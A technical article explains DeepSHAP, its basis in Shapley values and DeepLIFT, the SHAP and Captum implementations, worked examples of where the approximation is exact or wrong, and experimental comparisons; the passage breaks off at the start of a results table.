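# DeepSHAP: approximating Shapley values for deep networks with DeepLIFT

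## What DeepSHAP computes and how

DeepSHAP explains single predictions of a neural network. Given a trained network and one input, it assigns each input feature a number, called its attribution, that estimates how far the feature moved the output up or down. The features might be age, sex and blood pressure in a network that predicts mortality from medical records, or pixels in one that classifies images. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced DeepSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a fast way to approximate Shapley values, which are used in cooperative game theory to divide a payoff among the players who earned it. The Python library shap, which grew out of the same paper, implements DeepSHAP as DeepExplainer.

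### The Shapley value and its cost

Imagine adding the features to the network one at a time, in some order. Each arrival changes the output by some amount. The Shapley value of a feature is the change it causes on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. For feature $i$ out of $M$ features this comes to

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

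Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ ranges over the subsets that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Building on a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young, Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions and a constant base value add up to the prediction, and a missing feature gets zero. Finally, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its attribution does not fall.

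The formula leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent, since a network with 20 inputs needs 20 numbers. DeepSHAP takes the missing values from a background sample (other names are baseline and reference), an input that stands in for whatever is absent. To evaluate a subset $S$, take the features in $S$ from the input $x$ and the rest from the background sample $b$, and run the network on the hybrid. With a background set of $K$ samples, $v(S)$ is the average output over the $K$ hybrids:

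$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b} f(x_S,\,b_{\text{rest}})$$

Filling in absent features this way ignores the values of the present ones, so a hybrid may combine a toddler's height with an adult's weight. The Shapley values that result are called marginal, or interventional, and these are what DeepSHAP estimates. For conditional Shapley values, the absent features are instead drawn from their distribution given the present ones, so a toddler's height would come with a toddler's weight. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional version and reached the marginal one by assuming that the features are independent.

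Computing either exactly is infeasible for most networks. $M$ features have $2^M$ subsets, and each subset requires one run of the network per background sample. With 25 features, there are about 33 million subsets, so explaining one prediction with 100 background samples takes more than three billion runs. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has about $10^{236}$ subsets of pixels.

### DeepLIFT

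DeepSHAP avoids the subsets by borrowing the machinery of DeepLIFT, an earlier attribution method by Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje. DeepLIFT runs the network twice, on the input and on a single background sample, and works with the differences between the two runs. Write $\Delta x_i$ for the difference in feature $i$ and $\Delta o$ for the difference in the output. DeepLIFT divides $\Delta o$ into contributions $C_i$, one per feature, such that

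$$\sum_i C_i=\Delta o$$

In DeepLIFT, this property is called summation-to-delta. DeepSHAP inherits an averaged version, called additivity, local accuracy or efficiency, in which the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background set.

To find the contributions, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it, $m_i=C_i/\Delta x_i$. It resembles a derivative, except that it describes the whole finite step from the background sample to the input, where a derivative describes an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If feature $i$ acts on the output through hidden units $j$, then

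$$m_{i\to o}=\sum_j m_{i\to j}\,m_{j\to o}$$

Because of this chain rule, one backward pass from the output to the inputs yields the multipliers of all features at once.

What remains is to choose a multiplier for each kind of unit. In a linear layer it is simply the weight. For a nonlinear unit with one input, such as a ReLU (which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero), the usual choice is the Rescale rule:

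$$m=\frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}}$$

Implementations replace the derivative with this ratio and use standard automatic differentiation for the rest of the computation, an approach Marco Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2018. When the difference in input is so close to zero that the division would be numerically unstable, implementations use the ordinary derivative instead.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explain the Rescale rule in terms of Shapley values in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. A ReLU has a single input, so that input's Shapley value is exactly the full change in the ReLU's output. The rule then divides this change among the features in proportion to $w_i\,\Delta x_i$, as if the unit were linear. This second step is an approximation because it treats the sum and the nonlinearity as separate functions, while the features' exact Shapley values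 depend on the two combined.

DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, delays that separation by one step. It sorts the contributions to a unit into a positive and a negative group and treats the groups as two players. If $g(p,n)$ is the unit's output for given values of the groups, with $p,n$ from the input and $p_0,n_0$ from the background sample, the positive group gets

$$\tfrac12\big[g(p,n)-g(p_0,n)\big]+\tfrac12\big[g(p,n_0)-g(p_0,n_0)\big]$$

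which is the Shapley formula for two players. Each group's share then passes back linearly to its members. This costs more than Rescale, and should bring the result closer to the Shapley values when positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

### The recursion of 2017

A year before DeepSHAP was named, Lundberg and Lee (2016) connected DeepLIFT to Shapley values in a workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. They observed that DeepLIFT's attributions are Shapley values of a linearized copy of the network, and that Shapley values could therefore replace DeepLIFT's "intuitive, but arbitrary" choices of how to linearize each unit.

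The 2017 paper turned this into a recursion. For example, a small network might have inputs $y_1,y_2,\dots$ that feed two components, $x_1=f_1(y)$ and $x_2=f_2(y)$, which feed an output component $f_3(x_1,x_2)$. Here $\phi_j(f_3)$ is the Shapley value of $x_j$ in $f_3$ taken alone, $\phi_i(f_j)$ is the Shapley value of $y_i$ in $f_j$, and $E$ is the mean.

$$m_{x_j\to f_3}=\frac{\phi_j(f_3)}{x_j-E[x_j]}$$

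$$m_{y_i\to f_j}=\frac{\phi_i(f_j)}{y_i-E[y_i]}\qquad j=1,2$$

$$m_{y_i\to f_3}=\sum_{j=1}^{2}m_{y_i\to f_j}\,m_{x_j\to f_3}$$

$$\phi_i(\text{whole network})\approx m_{y_i\to f_3}\,\big(y_i-E[y_i]\big)$$

The first two lines turn Shapley values of single components into multipliers. The third is DeepLIFT's chain rule, and the fourth turns the combined multiplier back into an attribution for the input feature. The "≈" in the last line is the only source of error, because the Shapley values of a composed function cannot in general be derived from those of its parts by multiplication. But this approximation means DeepSHAP only has to compute Shapley values for small components. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that these have quick analytic solutions for linear functions, activation functions with one input, and max pooling (a layer that keeps the largest value in each small window).

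### The algorithm today

The equations above compare the input with the mean input, a choice that Chen and colleagues later corrected. The current algorithm compares it with actual background samples, one at a time:

1. Run the network on the input $x$ and on one background sample $b$, and store the value of every unit in both runs.
2. Start from the output to be explained and move backward, giving each unit its multiplier and combining multipliers by the chain rule, until every input feature has one.
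3. Multiply each feature's multiplier by its difference $x_i-b_i$. These are the attributions relative to $b$.
4. Repeat for every other background sample.
5. Average each feature's attributions over the background set.

Steps 4 and 5 add no error. Chen and colleagues proved that the Shapley value for a whole background set equals the average of the Shapley values for its individual samples. Because $v(S)$ is an average over background samples and the Shapley formula is linear in $v$, the proof can swap the two sums, applying the formula to each sample first and averaging afterwards. All the approximation error therefore comes from step 2. With 100 background samples, DeepSHAP needs 100 pairs of runs and 100 backward passes, regardless of the number of features.

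A network with a single ReLU is small enough to follow by hand. Let the network be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

with the input $(2,1)$ and two background samples, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. On the input the ReLU receives $2+1-1=2$ and the output is 2.

For the background sample $(0,0)$, the ReLU receives $-1$ and outputs 0. From this run to the run on the input being explained, the ReLU's input rises by 3 and its output by 2, so the Rescale rule gives it the multiplier $2/3$. Both weights are 1, so each feature also has the multiplier $2/3$. The features differ from the background sample by 2 and 1, so their attributions are $(4/3,\,2/3)$, which sum to 2, the full change in output.

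With $(1,1)$ as the background sample, the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1. Its input and output both rise by 1, so the multiplier is 1. The first feature differs from the background by 1 and the second matches it, so the attributions are $(1,0)$. Any feature that matches the background sample always gets an attribution of zero.

The average of the two is

$$\left(\frac{4/3+1}{2},\ \frac{2/3+0}{2}\right)=\left(\frac76,\ \frac13\right)$$

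which sums to 1.5. The average prediction on the background set is $(0+1)/2=0.5$, and $2-0.5=1.5$, as additivity requires. RevealCancel would have produced the same numbers here, because no feature pushes the ReLU downward and the negative group is empty.

### DeepExplainer

DeepExplainer accepts TensorFlow models, Keras models that run on TensorFlow, and PyTorch models. In October 2026, the package description for SHAP version 0.54.1 still labelled PyTorch support "preliminary". The user supplies the model and a background set. According to SHAP's documentation, the running time grows in proportion to the size of that set, so it recommends using a random sample of the training data rather than all of it. For a network with several outputs, such as one per class, DeepExplainer computes separate attributions for each output, or only for the top few if the user asks. For PyTorch models, it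 can also compute attributions for the inputs to an intermediate layer.

SHAP's source file *deep_tf.py*, in a version from the time of TensorFlow 2.4, assigns rules to single operations as follows.

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional layers, average pooling, batch normalization, sums, reshaping | Ordinary derivative, since these are linear |
| ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus, exponential, square | Rescale |
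| Product, quotient, or larger or smaller of two quantities that both depend on the input | Shapley value for two players |
| Softmax | Split into exponential, sum and division, each with its own rule |
| Max pooling | Whole change in output to one position |

The RevealCancel rule is missing, according to the file's opening comment, but the code does use the two-player Shapley formula wherever an operation combines two varying quantities. For a product $ab$ that was $a_0b_0$ on the background sample, the formula credits the first factor with $(a-a_0)(b+b_0)/2$ and the second with $(b-b_0)(a+a_0)/2$.

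The code handles max pooling differently from the 2017 plan. If the window's maximum is higher for the input than for the background sample, the code credits the entire rise to the position that holds the maximum in the input. If it is lower, the code assigns the entire drop to the position that holds the maximum in the background sample. This preserves additivity, but it doesn't give the Shapley values of the max function. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they earn 5 dollars, one for each correct answer by the highest scorer. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because the second man would have earned 4 dollars without the first. With a background sample of zeros, the max-pooling rule gives the first man all 5 dollars.

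DeepExplainer tends to go wrong on operations outside the list. In TensorFlow's older graph mode, an unlisted operation keeps its ordinary derivative, which is correct only if the operation is linear. In eager mode, the default since TensorFlow 2, DeepExplainer looks up every operation under a special name that exists only for listed ones, so an unlisted operation stops the computation with an error.

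*PyTorch Deep Explainer* (gabrieltseng, 2018), the code contribution that added PyTorch support, attached the rules to module objects, the building blocks from which PyTorch users assemble a network. A ReLU therefore received the Rescale rule only if it was written as a module, not as a function call inside the network's code. Lundberg accepted the contribution and predicted that this limitation "will probably cause trouble for people". SHAP has since added support for the SELU activation in both frameworks and for Keras 3 in 2024, and for PyTorch's Identity and Flatten layers in 2025 (*Release notes*, 2026).

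If DeepSHAP missed the ReLU in the worked example and used its ordinary slope, the attributions would not sum to 2, as they should. The slope is 1 at the input, which would give attributions of $(2,1)$, and 0 at the background sample $(0,0)$, which would give $(0,0)$.

DeepExplainer runs an additivity check by default to catch such failures. After averaging, it adds up the attributions and compares the total with the prediction minus the average prediction on the background set. In the 2.4-era file, a gap of 0.01 or more raises an error, with a message that lists rounding or an operation without full support as the possible cause. Because the threshold is absolute, a network with outputs in the thousands can fail the check through rounding alone, while one with outputs around 0.001 could pass with badly wrong attributions. Users therefore have to judge the gap against the scale of their outputs.

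In tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, rounding alone produced gaps of at most about $10^{-6}$ on a CPU and up to about $5\times10^{-4}$ on a GPU. Tangermeme is a genomics library with its own version of the algorithm, and the tutorial used Beluga, a network that predicts protein binding from DNA.

Passing the check means that the total is right, but it may still be divided incorrectly among the features. The worked example passes with $(7/6,\,1/3)$, although the exact Shapley values are $(5/4,\,1/4)$.

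### Captum, and a second meaning of the name

PyTorch users can also use Captum, an open-source attribution library from Meta, whose DeepLiftShap class follows the same five steps. It can return the additivity gap for every pair of input and background sample, which is more informative than DeepExplainer's single comparison, where errors of opposite sign may cancel in the average. Like DeepExplainer, Captum implements only the Rescale rule and uses a winner-takes-all treatment of max pooling. It does support many function calls as well as modules, but it raises an error if a network uses one ReLU module in several places.

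Captum and DeepExplainer can give different attributions for the same network. For a softmax module, Captum divides the change in each class's probability by the change in that class's own score, so the scores of the competing classes usually receive no credit. DeepExplainer splits the softmax into its parts and distributes credit among all the scores. Explaining the scores before the softmax avoids this discrepancy.

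Chen and colleagues also used the name "DeepSHAP" for an extension to chains of different models, such as a neural network that extracts features and passes them to a tree model. Any model with computable Shapley values can replace a component in the recursion. In the tree example, an exact algorithm for trees computes the attributions of the extracted features. Dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from its reference value gives a multiplier, which the Rescale rule carries back through the network. The same construction can explain a model's loss as well as its output. The later journal version calls this extension G-DeepSHAP, leaving "DeepSHAP" for the method on a single neural network.

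## Where the approximation is exact and where it fails

Averaging over the background set adds no error, as Chen and colleagues proved in 2019, and the argument takes one line. Let $v_b(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\text{rest}})$ be the output when $b$ is the only background sample, and let $w(S)$ stand for the fraction in the Shapley formula. Since $v$ is the mean of the $v_b$,

$$\phi_i=\sum_S w(S)\Big[\frac1K\sum_b v_b(S\cup\{i\})-\frac1K\sum_b v_b(S)\Big]=\frac1K\sum_b\underbrace{\sum_S w(S)\big[v_b(S\cup\{i\})-v_b(S)\big]}_{\text{Shapley value for }b\text{ alone}}$$

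We can swap the two sums because the same $K$ samples have equal weight for every subset $S$. The swap would fail for conditional Shapley values, which give more weight to samples that resemble the input on the features in $S$, so the weights change with $S$.

Researchers averaged attributions over baselines before anyone proved that doing so was correct. The DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), averaged over shuffled copies of each DNA sequence being explained. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) named the averaged quantity Random Baseline Shapley and pointed out that it was already implicit in one of Lundberg and Lee's equations.

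### The mean input as reference

The 2017 version of DeepSHAP used a single reference, the mean input. Lundberg and Lee arrived at this choice through two simplifying assumptions, that the features are independent and that the model is linear. For a linear model, the average output over many background samples equals the output at the average sample, so one pass with the mean as the reference is enough.

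A ReLU breaks that equality. In the worked example, $f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the input is $(2,1)$, and the background samples $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have mean $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The ReLU's input and output are both 0 at the mean and both 2 at $(2,1)$, so its multiplier is 1 and the attributions are $(1.5,\,0.5)$. These sum to 2, but the prediction exceeds the average prediction over the background samples by only 1.5.

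The backward pass gives $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which are the exact Shapley values when $(0.5,\,0.5)$ is the only background sample. The error comes from using the mean as the background, because $f$ is 0 at the mean while the mean of $f$ is 0.5. For a single ReLU, the total is either correct or too large because the function is convex. In a deeper network, it can be too large or too small. Running a separate pass for each background sample avoids the problem.

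### The right total, divided wrongly

With two features it is easy to compute the exact values. For the background sample $(0,0)$ the four hybrids give

$$f(0,0)=0,\quad f(2,0)=1,\quad f(0,1)=0,\quad f(2,1)=2$$

The first feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The second raises it by 0 or 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. For $(1,1)$, the second feature already matches the background, so the first gets the whole change of 1.

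| Background sample | Exact Shapley values | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $(1.5,\ 0.5)$ | $(4/3,\ 2/3)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| Average | $(1.25,\ 0.25)$ | $(7/6,\ 1/3)$ |

Both averages sum to 1.5, but DeepSHAP overstates the second feature by a third. The additivity check would equally accept $(0.75,\,0.75)$ or $(0,\,1.5)$.

The error arises because the backward pass uses the network's values at only two of the four points, $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Between these points the ReLU has an average slope of $2/3$, which the pass applies to both features. It never runs the network on $(2,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Those two runs would show that only the first feature can push the ReLU's input above its threshold by itself.

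The error therefore comes from the Rescale rule's second step, the linear split among the features, which Chen and colleagues called "clearly an approximation". The split is exact in several cases. If the input differs from the background sample in only one feature, additivity allows only one answer. If every ReLU stays on the same side of its threshold for all hybrids, as happened with $(1,1)$, the network is linear over the whole region that the Shapley formula uses. And if each feature runs through its own subnetwork and the outputs are only added at the end, each subnetwork's change in output is due to a single feature.

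DeepSHAP is exact for a fully linear network, whatever the input and background. In a network $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+c$, adding feature $i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the feature's background value. This change is the same no matter which features are already present, so it is the Shapley value. The backward pass multiplies the weights along each path from feature to output and adds up the paths, which gives the same $w_i$. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) stated the result for a background of zeros, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proved it for any background sample. Linear networks are also the only case where the 2017 version's mean reference gives the right answer.

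### One group of inputs or two

The 2021 paper describes DeepLIFT's two rules, Rescale and RevealCancel, as "k-partition" approximations. Such an approximation sorts a unit's inputs into $k$ groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides it linearly among the group's members. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two.

The second group matters when inputs cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

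$$\min(a,b)=a-\text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

With $a=3$, $b=2$ and a background of zeros, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1. Rescale therefore gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1 and attributes $3$ of its output to $a$ and $-2$ to $b$. The network outputs $a$ minus the ReLU's output, so Rescale's final attributions are $3-3=0$ for $a$ and $0-(-2)=2$ for $b$.

The exact values are $(1,1)$. Neither number can raise the minimum above 0 alone, so each adds nothing if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second. RevealCancel puts $a$ in the positive group and $b$ in the negative one:

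$$\text{positive: }\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(1)-\text{ReLU}(-2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(3)-\text{ReLU}(0)\big]=2$$

$$\text{negative: }\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(1)-\text{ReLU}(3)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\text{ReLU}(-2)-\text{ReLU}(0)\big]=-1$$

Subtracting these from the direct path gives $3-2=1$ for $a$ and $0+1=1$ for $b$, as it should.

Rescale's attributions are also unstable in this example. At $(2.01,\,2)$ it assigns all the credit to $b$, and at $(1.99,\,2)$ all of it to $a$, although the minimum changes by only 0.01.

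RevealCancel gave the exact Shapley values for the minimum because each group had only one member. When all inputs move the sum in the same direction, there is only one group and the rule reduces to Rescale, so it doesn't help with $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. Using more groups would help, but $k$ groups have $2^k$ combinations, and a unit in a trained network may have hundreds of inputs.

Whether the Shapley answer is always preferable is also debatable. For the minimum of 1 and 3, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a straight line from background to input) gives all the credit to the smaller number, as Rescale does. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered the choice between this and the Shapley split "somewhat subjective".

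Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes preferred Rescale to RevealCancel. Suppose a ReLU has a threshold of 10 and receives contributions of $12$ and $-4$. Their sum, 8, is below the threshold, so the ReLU outputs 0. Rescale gives both inputs zero. RevealCancel gives them $1$ and $-1$, because the first would have crossed the threshold without the second. Those are the exact Shapley values for this unit, but the zeros are more useful if anything below the threshold is noise. In their DNA network, Shrikumar and colleagues reduced noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected one.

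### The chain rule, and one function written three ways

DeepSHAP has a second problem that better rules for single units don't fix. It combines the units' results by multiplying them, as in the chain rule. Ancona and colleagues objected that "the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values".

Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the same objection to DeepLIFT two years earlier. The inequality they printed to illustrate it is an equality when units form a single chain, because the intermediate difference cancels. The chain rule fails only where several inputs meet. Their worked counterexample is sound, however, and shows a serious problem: the attributions depend on how the function is written.

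Their two networks are

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, then $\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ are equal. If $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output 0. The networks therefore compute the same function, and an attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance would give them the same attributions.

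With input $(3,1)$ and a background of zeros, the outer ReLU's input in the first network rises from $-1$ to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. Rescale therefore gives it a multiplier of $1/2$, and the attributions are $(1.5,\,-0.5)$. In the second network, the inner ReLU has already applied the threshold, and its output rises from 0 to 2. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1 and the attributions are $(2,\,-1)$.

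Both networks output 0 for the hybrid $(0,0)$, 2 for $(3,0)$, 0 for $(0,1)$ and 1 for $(3,1)$. The exact Shapley values depend only on these outputs, so they are $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ for both networks. Rescale gives these values for the first network but not for the second.

RevealCancel gets both right but fails on a third way of writing the function. In the table, $r_1$ and $r_2$ stand for $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$.

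| Network | Rescale | RevealCancel | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(r_1-1-r_2)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ |
| $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-r_2)$ | $(2,\ -1)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ |
| $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(r_1-r_2)-1)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(1.25,\ -0.25)$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ |

The last row shows the error that comes from the chain rule alone. The middle ReLU rises from 0 to 2, and RevealCancel splits this into $2.5$ and $-0.5$, which are the exact Shapley values for that unit. The outer ReLU has one input, so its multiplier of $1/2$ is also exact. Multiplying them still gives the wrong Shapley values for the whole network, so DeepSHAP would not be exact even with exact rules at every unit.

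DeepSHAP's error cannot be bounded from a network's outputs alone. Subtracting the second network from the first gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. Because the subtraction is linear, Rescale's attributions subtract as well, so at $(3,1)$ the new network receives $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. These attributions sum to zero, so they pass the additivity check. Adding ten copies of this network to another network with the same two inputs would leave every output unchanged but move 5 units of credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$ at that point.

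Training is unlikely to produce an example this contrived. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a milder case, in which a network has more parameters than it needs. Training can then reach different parameter values that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, so two training runs could yield identical predictions with different explanations.

### What the uniqueness theorem supports

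Lundberg and Lee motivated DeepSHAP with their uniqueness theorem. They reasoned that DeepLIFT already produced additive attributions and gave zero to missing features, and that only Shapley values do both and are also consistent, so DeepLIFT should be adapted to approximate Shapley values.

This is a good reason to aim for Shapley values, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover approximations. The theorem implies that any additive attributions that give zero to missing features but differ from the Shapley values must violate consistency. DeepSHAP's attributions do differ, and the pair of equivalent networks shows the violation. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when its contributions stay the same or grow. If two networks compute the same function, each feature's contributions are the same in both, so neither network can give it a lower attribution than the other.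 DeepSHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1.5 in one network and 2 in the other.

DeepSHAP applies the theorem to the components of a network. This adds nothing for a ReLU or a sigmoid, because additivity alone determines the value for a single input, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule already gives that value. The theorem matters only for components with several inputs, such as a product or max pooling, and DeepExplainer doesn't use the Shapley values for max pooling.

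Sundararajan and Najmi raised a different objection to the appeal to uniqueness, one that would apply even to an exact algorithm. The theorem gives a unique set of attributions only after someone has defined $v(S)$, and researchers have defined it in many ways, with very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* lists SHAP as implementation invariant and DeepLIFT as not. This is correct for the exact values that "SHAP" originally meant, but DeepSHAP, like DeepLIFT, is not implementation invariant.

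### Bias, and the case for speed

The survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepSHAP's results as biased estimates of marginal Shapley values and attributes the bias to the chain rule and the local approximations. Lundberg and Lee, who invented DeepSHAP, co-wrote the survey.

Many general-purpose methods run the network on a random selection of hybrids, so their results scatter around the exact values. This sampling noise shrinks as the number of runs grows. DeepSHAP's bias doesn't shrink with repetition, because a fixed background set yields the same numbers every time. With $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the answer is always $(7/6,\,1/3)$. A larger background set may represent the population better, and errors of opposite sign may partly cancel in the average, but this cancellation is not guaranteed.

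In 2019, Chen and colleagues defended the approximation as fast and guaranteed to be additive. Additivity is less of an advantage than it sounds, because any method can have it by spreading the remaining gap in the total evenly over the features, as the 2022 survey explains.

DeepSHAP's speed is the stronger argument that it can't be exact for every network. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. A backward pass that was both fast and exact for every network would imply that P = NP. Fast exact algorithms exist for linear models and decision trees, but a fast method for neural networks in general has to give up some exactness.

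Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that DeepSHAP is not guaranteed to satisfy axioms such as implementation invariance. They recommended it for debugging models and finding scientific leads to investigate, especially when the model or the number of features is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggested running a method with guarantees to completion or using a directly interpretable model. Ancona and colleagues estimated that exact Shapley values can feasibly be computed for up to about 20 to 25 features, so speed may not be a reason to use DeepSHAP on medical or financial data with few features.

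## How close DeepSHAP comes in experiments

Theory shows that DeepSHAP can be wrong, but not how large its errors are on the networks people train. The direct way to measure these errors is to compare DeepSHAP's values with exact Shapley values for the same network, input and background set. The paper that introduced DeepSHAP reported no such comparison.

### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people are paid to do small online tasks. In one, 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, because it adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second. In the other study, 52 people divided the 5 dollars won by the three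 men in the quiz example. The answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the attributions from DeepLIFT or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input.

These results support Shapley values as a way of dividing credit, but they don't test DeepSHAP, because neither study involved a neural network. The quiz study even counts against DeepExplainer's current code, because participants leaned toward the Shapley split of 3, 2 and 0, while the code's max-pooling rule gives the first man all the credit.

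Lundberg and Lee also tested explanations of a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each method chose 20% of the pixels to mask to turn an 8 into a 3, and was scored by the resulting change in log odds over 20 images. Methods closer to Shapley values did better. However, the results labelled "SHAP" came from Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose method that runs the model on random hybrids (with 50,000 samples here) and estimates Shapley values by weighted linear regression.

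The method most similar to DeepSHAP in this test was a revised DeepLIFT from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. That paper introduced the RevealCancel rule, which DeepExplainer lacks. The comparison was also uneven, because both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalized form of the scores before the softmax, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output.

### Comparisons with exact values

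In 2019, Ancona and colleagues knew of no exhaustive evaluation of how accurately the fast methods approximate Shapley values in deep networks. They compared several of these methods while testing their own, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP).

DASP estimates what a feature adds, on average, to a random subset of features of a given size. The weighted sum that enters a first-layer unit varies from subset to subset. DASP approximates this variation with a normal distribution and passes its mean and variance through the network layer by layer, so it doesn't have to draw the subsets one by one. It repeats this for every feature and for several subset sizes, so an MNIST image with 784 pixels takes at least 784 passes, while DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

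The comparison covered three networks.

| Task | Network | Features | Inputs explained | Source of the reference values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease, from age, sex and voice measurements | Fully connected | 18 | 100 | Exact calculation, 262,144 runs per input |
| Short patterns in DNA | Two convolutional layers, average pooling, one fully connected layer | 200 | 50 | Sampling, about 800,000 iterations per input |
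| MNIST digits | LeNet-5, with two convolutional layers, max pooling and three fully connected layers | 784 | 50 | Sampling until convergence, about 6 million runs |

Ancona and colleagues evaluated DeepLIFT with Rescale and with RevealCancel, using zeros as the only background sample. They measured the root mean squared error and the Spearman rank correlation, which shows whether two methods put the features in the same order. They left out DeepSHAP because, with that background, it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with Rescale, so the Rescale results also apply to DeepSHAP.

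DASP came closer to the Shapley values than DeepLIFT on all three tasks. Sampling methods became more accurate than DASP, but only after many more runs of the network. On the DNA task, the most accurate form of DeepLIFT was the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended. Ancona and colleagues plotted the errors without giving their values. They described backward-pass methods as "fast but coarse" approximations.

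This is good evidence that DeepSHAP is less accurate than a slower alternative on real networks. But it applies only to a single background sample, so it doesn't show how much the errors cancel over a larger set.

Chen and colleagues made a smaller comparison in 2019, on a single unit:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$$

The experiment used a background of zeros and 100 random inputs, with each feature between $-1000$ and $1000$, and measured error as the mean absolute difference from the exact Shapley values. A modified rule called RevealCancel-Mean, which presumably splits the contributions at their mean instead of at zero, was far more accurate than Rescale and modestly more accurate than the original RevealCancel.

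These results are also plotted without numbers, but they are easy to calculate for one input, $(500,\,100,\,-300,\,-200)$, where the output rises from 100 on the background sample to 200.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 358.3 | 75.0 | −191.7 | −141.7 | 0 |
| Rescale | 500.0 | 100.0 | −300.0 | −200.0 | 83.3 |
| RevealCancel | 333.3 | 66.7 | −180.0 | −120.0 | 16.7 |

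Every row sums to 100, as additivity requires. The ReLU is active on both the background sample and the input, so Rescale treats it as linear and gives each feature its full value. But in many of the hybrids, the negative features switch the ReLU off, which limits how much any feature can change the output.

The test was hard for Rescale. Four random features all have the same sign only one time in eight, so most inputs mix positive and negative contributions, which is the case RevealCancel was designed for. The test used only one unit, so it left out the error that the chain rule adds in deeper networks.

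### Ablation tests

Chen and colleagues have relied more on ablation tests, which don't require exact Shapley values. The experimenter ranks the features by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones with neutral values such as averages, and records the change in the output. Replacing the features with the largest positive attributions should make the output fall quickly.

The journal paper on G-DeepSHAP, which extends DeepSHAP to chains of different models, reports three main comparisons with general-purpose methods. Chen and colleagues tested G-DeepSHAP against LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

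| Data | Models | Features removed | Result for G-DeepSHAP | Speed |
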